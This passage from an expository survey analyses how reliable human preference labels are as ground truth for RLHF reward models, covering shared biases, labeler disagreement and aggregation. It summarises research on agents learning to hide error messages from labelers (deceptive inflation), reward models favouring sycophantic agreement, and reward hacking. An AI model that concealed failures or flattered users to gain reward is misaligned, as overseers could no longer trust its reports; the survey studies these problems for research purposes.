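In the last two rows, the labelers agree equally often, but the reward models' two scores are swapped. A developer who sees one model score 84% and another 77% can't tell from the labels which is better. A majority vote doesn't help, because it removes the random error but leaves the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the same concern about labelers who work under the same conditions. Those conditions may bias them all in the same direction, and quality checks based on agreement would miss it.

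A shared bias can also pass the additivity test. Xing models the log-odds of choosing one response over another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the labeler would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention the labeler gives to that difference, and $\eta$ is a pull toward one response that has nothing to do with reward. If labelers give every pair the same attention and each response has a fixed pull of its own, from a familiar format for instance, the log-odds add up around every loop. A Bradley–Terry reward then fits the choices perfectly, but it is the ground-truth reward multiplied by $\beta$ plus the pull of the format. Xing proves that without further assumptions, choices alone can't separate reward, attention and pull, however many there are.

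### Evidence of shared bias

Length is the easiest bias to measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that always choosing the longer response matches an estimated 57.1% of the human labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Choosing at random would match 50%. Some of the difference is presumably legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful information.

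*Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weaken the link between response length and reward. Both lowered accuracy on preference labels and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favor the longer response. The methods may have removed useful information, or they may have removed a length bias that the labels share. Measured accuracy would fall in either case, so the drop doesn't show which happened.

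In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated style from content by using a language model to rewrite responses, exaggerating one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of reward models and of language models acting as judges.

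The models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model scored responses with them higher (+0.36), so the bias doesn't simply copy what labelers want. In a sample of 2,500 training examples where only one response had list formatting, the formatted response was labeled as the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can learn a modest pattern like this and apply it to responses where people wouldn't.

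Lists were the exception. Reward models and people both strongly preferred them, and the two disagreed only about 15% of the time. Whether this preference counts as a bias depends on whether lists make answers better, which we can't tell from the labels.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated response was rejected. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but this improvement barely changed their overall accuracy on RewardBench.

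Labelers may also favor responses that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show when this bias ends up in the reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair agreeing responses with corrective ones and average, over the pairs, the log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and data are unlimited, agreeing responses get a higher average reward than corrective ones exactly when this average log-odds is above zero.

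Because the test averages log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on four of five pairs, and the correction 95% of the time on the fifth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is (4 × 0.41 − 2.94)/5, or about −0.26. The reward is higher for correction on average, even though labelers choose agreement more often on most pairs.

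To see how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts containing false beliefs and generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then tried *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n made the selected response more likely to agree with the false belief on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less likely to on the others.

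This experiment measured reward models, not labelers, so some of the tilt could come from reward models that fail to recognize the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of human preference data that points to labelers as one source, since people tended to choose responses that match the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the labeler also wrote the prompt, as in Chatbot Arena, because that person may hold the false belief.

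The evidence covers biases that researchers know how to look for. *BA-DPO* (2026), which studies whether training absorbs biases that annotators share, notes that anyone can measure length and formatting in any preference dataset. The paper used planted bias to study labels biased by markers of gender or race, because its authors knew of no public dataset that both identified its annotators and contained responses with such markers.

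### Labelers who can't see everything

A labeler with sound values and no stylistic bias can still choose the worse response if they cannot see something important. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI agent has to install software and the labeler sees only the log. If the installation fails, the log shows an error message, unless the agent has suppressed error messages.

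Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 because the user won't know to fix it, and not trying 0. A labeler compares logs from two failed installations, one with an error message and one without. For the log without a message, the labeler thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. That log's expected value is then −0.6, which is higher than −5, so the labeler prefers the hidden failure. To choose correctly, the labeler would need to be more than 83% sure that the agent hid a failure.

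Lang and colleagues prove a general result about where this leads. Let $J$ be a policy's true average reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average reward that labelers would estimate from what they see. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

where $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which labelers overestimate the policy's behavior and $E^{-}$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. When the same events always produce the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited labels favors the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compare such a policy with one that is truly best, and suppose neither is best by the other's measure. The first has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so $E^{+} - E^{-}$ must be larger for it. Labelers must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

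Hiding error messages is an example of what the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. In what it calls *overjustification*, the policy gives up real reward to make a better impression. For example, if labelers suspect that a silent log means the agent skipped the job, the agent may learn to print a long log that the user would rather not see.

Measured accuracy won't reveal either problem if the people who label the test set see the same logs. A reward model that scores silent logs higher will predict their labels correctly, and labelers who reason alike will agree with one another.

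Developers might try to correct for what labelers can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations where they knew exactly what the labeler believed. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that took the labeler's beliefs into account found it in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. The correction can fail because some information never reaches the labels. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can infer only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes from the labels. Real labelers' beliefs are also much harder to write down than a simulated labeler's.

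Something similar can happen when the labeler is shown the whole response but misses part of it. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to label because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is easy to overlook, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Labelers may split almost evenly on both kinds, and a Bradley–Terry reward model treats both as near-ties. The number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with $1/(\beta^2\Delta^2)$, so halving labelers' attention quadruples the number of labels needed, and if they give the relevant difference no attention, more labels don't help.

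### Beliefs about the model

Labels can also depend on how capable the labeler thinks the model is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeler who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road, and one who expects mistakes should prefer the long one. Their labels will differ even if they have the same values and watch the same clips.

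The paper therefore models a choice as depending on how well things would go if the car continued to drive as the labeler imagines. It then bounds the cost of a mistaken belief. If the labeler misjudges the value of one action in one situation by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

in total reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss can be up to ten times the misjudgment. The proof assumes that labels contain no random error and that the policy stores a separate action for every situation.

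Simulations on a small grid with cliffs mostly support the idea that labels produce better policies when they are based on accurate beliefs about how the agent moves. When the agent made no random moves, labels based on perfect control led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for labels based on random moves half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, labels based on that rate led to −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels based on perfect control. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, labels based on perfect control did best.

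Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs change people's labels. Some participants first watched a car drive well, some watched one drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All participants then compared clips of legal driving, some faster and some more cautious. Of 259 participants, 138 remained after attention checks and balancing of the groups, and the analysis used only choices made with extreme confidence.

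People who had seen the crash leaned more toward cautious driving than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study shows that a short video can shift people's labels of the same clips, but not how much such beliefs matter when people compare chatbot answers.

### When there is no settled preference

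Each of these problems assumes that the labeler has a preference, which the label could get right or wrong. Survey researchers have long doubted that people always have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Researchers call answers from people with no real opinion *non-attitudes*. Psychologists also study *constructed preferences*, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The wording of the question can then change the answer, as when people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

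Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for both in two datasets for RLHF, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for similar prompts rated by the same person and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences.

By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of scores in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median person's rate of inconsistency was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile, because a robustness check at the same similarity threshold covers 43,933 pairs and gives a rate of 55%.

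Many of these differences may also be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses, and in the others people may have liked one response more. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the ratings, such as how graphic a description of animal abuse they requested. By the paper's classification, 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs of scores differed in the expected direction.

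The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by the most likely explanation.

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
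| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, went into the first category. This is weak support for the categories, because the researchers used the type of content to assign cases to them. The sample also contains only inconsistent scores, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are. The greeting's inconsistent scores also have a more ordinary explanation. A person could reasonably give a polite reply 100 because nothing is wrong with it or 50 because nothing is special about it, and might still always choose it over a rude one.

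The researchers used PluriHarms to test the effect of wording. Three of its seven pairs made essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7% of people's scores for these differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness under one wording and 0 under another. The share of differences above 30 points varied by topic, from 24% for the reactor request to 5% for a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives. On the pairs where one prompt should have seemed worse, 7.9% of scores clearly rated the other prompt as worse. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and others might disagree.

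### Does inconsistency change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent ratings don't average out, which makes the inconsistency matter more. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the ratings varied. Most people's average ratio was below 1, so their ratings varied somewhat less within themes than in random groups.

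People with below-median ratios rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the others did. To see whether this could change decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. They report that filtering out the less consistent people reversed the result on 18.6% of prompts.

That figure may be too high because it appears to combine two separate counts. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent people voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent people did. Together, these 28 changes equal 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If the figure does combine them, filtering out the less consistent people changes about 11% of verdicts.

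It's also unclear whether the new verdicts are better. The ratio may partly measure strictness, because prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can have a high ratio, while someone who rates everything about self-harm near 100 will have a low one.

The larger limitation for ranking accuracy is that both datasets contain ratings, while reward models usually learn from choices between two responses. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day is inconsistent by the 15-point rule but might make the same choices. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than rating an abstract quality, and that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. They didn't train reward models, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

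### Evidence from pairs

In Wu's experiment, 50 online participants chose between two AI responses and then explained their choice on a separate page. On 200 occasions, that page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed the swap only 9% of the time. Many went on to praise the rejected response, including one who praised the accuracy of an answer that called Lucifer a planet.

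The experiment shows that people don't hold firmly to many of these choices, but it doesn't show that 91% of labels are arbitrary or how often people would choose differently if asked again. Participants chose before the swap and couldn't see the responses side by side afterwards, so some may have forgotten the details or trusted the page to show their choice correctly. Some gave reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it at some level.

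The participants' choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data only 56% of the time. If both sets of labels contained independent random errors at the same rate, that rate would be about 33%, and a perfect reward model would match about 67% of the labels. But the participants were 50 online workers, who may have been less careful than the original labelers.

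### Could better methods absorb the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that statistical models of noise can already allow for unreliable people and difficult items. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. But modeling noise still presupposes an underlying preference, and they argue that answers that don't reflect one should be left out. Their argument is persuasive for greetings but less so for contested questions, where they admit that an unstable preference and a missing one can result in the same ratings.

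Ghafouri and colleagues reject another objection, that inattentive workers explain the results, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it. Screening out a few bad workers would therefore not be enough. The researchers concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the datasets developers use or how much they affect the resulting models.

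Repeating some items would be an inexpensive first step, and would show how often people contradict themselves, which a single label per pair can't. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labeling project would add about $250. Repetition wouldn't reveal a steady bias, or a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", because such a person gives the same answer every time.

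## When labelers disagree, whose reward is the reference?

Two careful labelers can choose different responses because they want different things. If each judges by a separate reward, a reward model's accuracy depends on which reward serves as the ground truth, whether one person's, the majority's or an average over everybody. Developers usually pool labels from many people without choosing between these, so the details of training and testing determine which one is used.

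### How often labelers disagree, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two datasets with several labels per pair of responses. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs and reported either a tie or a slight or significant preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The paper treats a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

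A pair counted as divided if labelers disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 were divided. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeler significantly preferred one response while at least one other significantly preferred the alternative.

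These frequencies don't prove that people's tastes differ. If labelers shared one reward and each erred independently 16% of the time, that would explain the 73% agreement in InstructGPT. Four such labelers would disagree on about half of all pairs. The researchers got better evidence by reading samples of divided pairs and recording the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
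|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. A labeler who wants a quick answer and one who wants a full discussion can prefer different responses and both be correct.

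The percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement without asking the labelers, and agreed with one another only moderately. But errors appear in a minority of the pairs that labelers disagreed on, so treating all disagreement as noise would discard a lot of accurate information about what people want.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two responses that divide people, but the one Zhang and colleagues trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores did not. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 points when labelers agreed on a winner, 1.34 when each response had a labeler who significantly preferred it, and 0.86 when most labelers reported a tie.

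The size of the gap therefore did not help identify divided pairs, those on which labelers disagreed. The researchers measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which labelers agree, where guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry reward models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training them on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made little difference.

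Language models that act as judges have the same problem. One judge picked a winner on 74% of the divided pairs in MultiPref, compared with 73% of the pairs where labelers agreed. WildBench is a benchmark scored by a language model. Of the 50 prompts in it that seemed most likely to divide people, 21 were requests where people could reasonably disagree about whether the model should answer or refuse. The judge favored answering on all 21, so a developer who had decided to refuse such requests would lose points.

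### What training does with mixed labels

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate, as in Xing's example.

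The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs sampled equally often, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that choose $a$ over $b$. When the loss is at its minimum, the fitted reward $\hat{r}$ satisfies, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat{r}(a) - \hat{r}(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

If the left side were smaller than the right, raising $a$'s score would reduce the loss, and if it were larger, lowering the score would. The left side is the sum of $a$'s predicted win rates, which is larger for responses with higher scores. The right side is the sum of its actual win rates, which is a constant multiple of its Borda count. The scores and Borda counts therefore rank the responses in the same order.

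Suppose three labelers rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The majorities again give the order A, B, C without a cycle, but the fitted reward ranks B first. If we set A's score to 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. It predicts that labelers choose B over A 58% of the time, but they actually choose A over B 60% of the time.

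Removing C reverses the order. With only A and B left, A wins 60% of the labels and gets the higher score. Whether A or B scores higher therefore depends on whether the dataset includes C, even though every labeler thinks C is worse than B.

How often each response appears in the comparisons can also affect the ranking. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often the options appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136.

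The five labelers also show how much accuracy depends on the reference. Each labeler gives three labels, for a total of 15.

| Reward's order | Majority labels | All 15 labels | The three who prefer A | The two who prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/3 | 11/15 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| B, A, C (fitted) | 2/3 | 10/15 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | 9/15 | 1/3 | 3/3 |

A developer who picks the reward with the highest accuracy would choose the order A, B, C, whether they test on majority labels or on all labels. Training produces B, A, C instead. The majority's order matches three people's preferences on every pair but is wrong on two of the three pairs for everyone else. The order from training is right on two of the three pairs for everyone. Choosing between the two orders is a question of fairness, which collecting more labels can't resolve.

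The Borda count also gives labelers a reason to lie. If the three who prefer A claimed to rank C above B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first with 60%. Test labels from the same people would contain the same lie, so measured accuracy wouldn't expose it.

### When a minority cares more

A label records which response someone prefers but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

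Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so including it is better on average. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, and so will a reward model trained on them. A reward that followed average value would have a measured accuracy of 20% on this pair.

If the information were worth only +2 to the low-income students, the average would be −0.4, and leaving it out would be better. The labels would be the same in both cases, so no method could determine from them which response is better on average.

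This example assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, so labels contain some information about strength of preference, but it may not be enough to identify the response with the higher average reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people prefer one response by 0.5 in reward, and the other 10% find it offensive and prefer the alternative by 10.5. The majority chooses the offensive response 62% of the time, and the minority almost never does. The offensive response therefore wins 56% of the labels, although its average reward is −0.1 and the alternative's is 0.5. The minority already chooses the alternative almost every time, so an even stronger preference would barely change the labels.

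The average is a debatable choice of reference. Shirali and colleagues argue for it because choices reveal each person's reward only up to an added constant. Those constants can change the result of a rule such as maximizing the reward of the worst-off person, but not how a weighted average ranks responses. Shirali and colleagues add that how to weight people is a policy question, and that there may be reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparing people also requires a common scale, and the Bradley–Terry model bases its scale on how consistently someone chooses. A decisive person would therefore count for more than a hesitant one who cares just as much.

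### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far training on pooled labels can fall short of the best average outcome. Each user $i$ in their model has a utility $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_i(x) - u_i(y)))$. A larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. The *distortion* of a training method is

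$$\max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest average utility that any allowed policy achieves}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best policy. A distortion of 3 means that in the worst case the trained policy gives users a third of the average utility they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user provides one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

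$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 2.5 when $\beta = 5$. In a population like the one used in the proof, a fifth of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, and the remaining four-fifths value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, every pair of responses splits the labels almost exactly in half, so you can't identify the special response from the labels. But its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

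How much worse a method can do than this depends on whether training limits the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The table gives approximate bounds for large $\beta$.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Grows at least exponentially with β |

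Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without a scalar reward, matches the best possible guarantee in both settings. RLHF does much worse with a KL limit because the labeled pairs don't match the responses the policy can give. Suppose most of the labels compare A or B with C. The reward model will fit those comparisons well but may score A and B in the wrong order. If the starting policy almost never produces C, the KL limit keeps the trained policy from producing it often, so the policy has to choose between A and B using those scores.

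Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the labeled pairs come from the starting policy itself. These are all worst-case bounds, so they don't measure how much welfare real users lose.

### Recovering the average reward

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the order of average rewards from anonymous labels, even if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In one proof, they multiply everyone's rewards by 100, then add indifferent people until the original group makes up 1% of the total. The average reward stays the same, but 99% of the labels are now coin flips. Repeating this with larger numbers makes the labels as uninformative as we like without changing the correct ranking.

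Knowing more about the labelers can help. Suppose people fall into a few equally common types, and one person of each type labels every pair. If each type follows the Bradley–Terry model, then

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{all types choose } y_1)}{P(\text{all types choose } y_2)} = \sum_{u} \big(r_u(y_1) - r_u(y_2)\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward of type $u$. The right side is the difference in average reward multiplied by the number of types. A developer can therefore learn the average reward by keeping only the pairs on which every type agrees.

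Keeping only the comparisons on which all labeler types agree can discard most of the data. For example, if two of three types prefer $y_1$ by 2 points and the third prefers $y_2$ by 6, then $y_2$ is better by 0.67 on average, but $y_1$ wins 59% of the pooled labels. All three types agree only 1.6% of the time, and when they do, they correctly choose $y_2$ in 88% of cases.

The paper's main theorem concerns methods that train a policy directly on labels, without a separate reward model. If there are more than three types of labeler, any such method that reliably finds the best policy for the average reward has to ignore every pair on which labelers disagree. Developers can instead train one reward model for each type and average the scores. That uses all the labels, but it requires knowing each labeler's type and training several models.

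One experiment simulated three types of labelers, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on their anonymous labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the true average reward. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. However, the researchers drew new labels for each pair until the types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the method's main drawback.

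### Giving each response a range of scores

A reward model can also represent disagreement by predicting a distribution of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues' model predicts a mean and a variance. To compare two responses, it treats their scores as random draws and calculates the chance of each possible label. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and variances until these chances match the shares of labelers who gave each label.

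Ranking accuracy barely registers the change, because it compares only the means.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |

The detection columns give the chance of correctly distinguishing a pair that labelers disagree on from one they agree on, where guessing would score 0.5. The new model is better at this, though far from reliable. Accuracy alone would give a developer no reason to prefer it.

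Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar pattern with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. They used Anthropic's preference data, in which labelers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. A model that predicted a distribution of scores did so for 32% when the researchers compared average scores, but for only 13% when they compared a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on the helpfulness labels was 66.2% with either score.

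Pessimism works here because a helpful but harmful answer scores well by one standard and badly by the other, so its scores are widely spread. But pessimism also gives anyone who strongly dislikes a response something close to a veto, so it isn't a neutral way to settle disagreements.

### Matching the share of people who prefer each response

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a weighted collection of rewards, called an ensemble. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response. For the five labelers above, an ensemble would be perfectly calibrated if it gave a weight of 0.6 to a reward that ranks the responses A, B, C and 0.4 to one that ranks them B, C, A.

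A small ensemble can approximate the preference shares of even a large population. Suppose we draw $k$ people at random and give each person's reward equal weight. For any pair, the expected squared difference between the ensemble's share and the true share is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 rewards, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

This argument shows that a good ensemble exists, but developers can't observe people's rewards and have to learn them from labels. Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, training each to correct the remaining errors. On four datasets, one of which used reward models in place of people, ensembles of two to four models were often better calibrated than any single reward could be.

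That comparison counts a single reward as a yes-or-no vote, which is off by at least 40 percentage points on a pair that splits people 60 to 40. A Bradley–Terry reward can predict 60%, so the result doesn't show that ensembles predict vote shares better than ordinary reward models do.

Calibrated rewards don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, either. Suppose people split evenly on every pair among A, B and C. Half the population might rank them A > B > C and the other half C > B > A, but the vote shares would be the same if half ranked them B > A > C and the other half C > A > B.

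Halpern and colleagues call accuracy "ill-suited" to this goal. In the example with five labelers, a reward picked at random from the perfectly calibrated ensemble for each pair matches a random labeler's choice 68% of the time on average. Always following the majority would match 73%, so a reward that ignores the minority scores higher on accuracy. Halpern and colleagues instead use the average squared error in the predicted shares, which is zero for the calibrated ensemble.

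### A separate reference for each user

If every user has their own reference, ranking accuracy again simply measures how often the reward model picks the response that user would prefer. Two labelers who want responses of different lengths no longer contradict each other. Individual references suit matters of taste better than questions of fact or safety, where Shirali and colleagues note that one standard for everyone may be preferable. Halpern and colleagues also worry that extensive personalization could create echo chambers.

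*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, built from 2,830 questions by different users. Each question comes with the user's earlier questions and a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one response that covered those points (the chosen response) and one that avoided them (the rejected response). Human raters gave the chosen responses between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. The rejected responses also scored slightly lower on general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0), so the pairs differ in more than personal fit.

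Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.94%. When the researchers gave it the list of points, it got 98% to 99% right. They attribute the gap to reward models' inability to infer what individual users want. But in the main test, the models saw nothing about the user except the question, so the 76% mostly reflects how well general standards of quality predict these users' preferences. The near-perfect score is also unsurprising, because the pairs were written from the list.

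Giving reward models the user's earlier questions usually made them less accurate, probably because their training data contained nothing similar. When another model first used those questions to predict which points the user would want covered, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on their original scores.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model and, separately, to train the small language model with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm. A larger language model judged the results against each user's list.

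The researchers report a strong relationship based on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. NDCG was 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, where 1 is a perfect match. But by their formula, any ranking of six models that puts the right one first scores at least 0.90. Spearman's rank correlation, which gives the whole ranking equal weight, was only 0.26 and 0.37. Two older personalized benchmarks had lower correlations, at 0.14 or below, but none of these correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.89 with six models.

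The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy also came first in both downstream tests, but the least accurate model came second in both. On questions about arts and entertainment, the least accurate model's accuracy was 48.5%, slightly below chance, yet PPO training with it raised the policy's score from 0.12 to 0.30. Another reward model was right on 63% of the same pairs, but training with it lowered the score to 0.007.

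## What do experiments use as the ground truth?

An experiment that tests labels or reward models against the ground truth needs a substitute for it. Some researchers use a strong reward model. Others use tasks with answers that a program can check, or pairs of responses in which one is worse by design. Choosing any of these substitutes settles some of the questions that human preferences leave open, which limits what the experiment can show about people.

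### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure *reward hacking*, in which the reward model's score rises while the ground-truth reward stalls or falls. Using human labelers would have required a huge number of comparisons, so they treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. A reward model used this way is a *simulated ground truth*.

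In each of 100,000 pairs, the response with the higher gold score became the chosen one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized policies against the small models and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score followed

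$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

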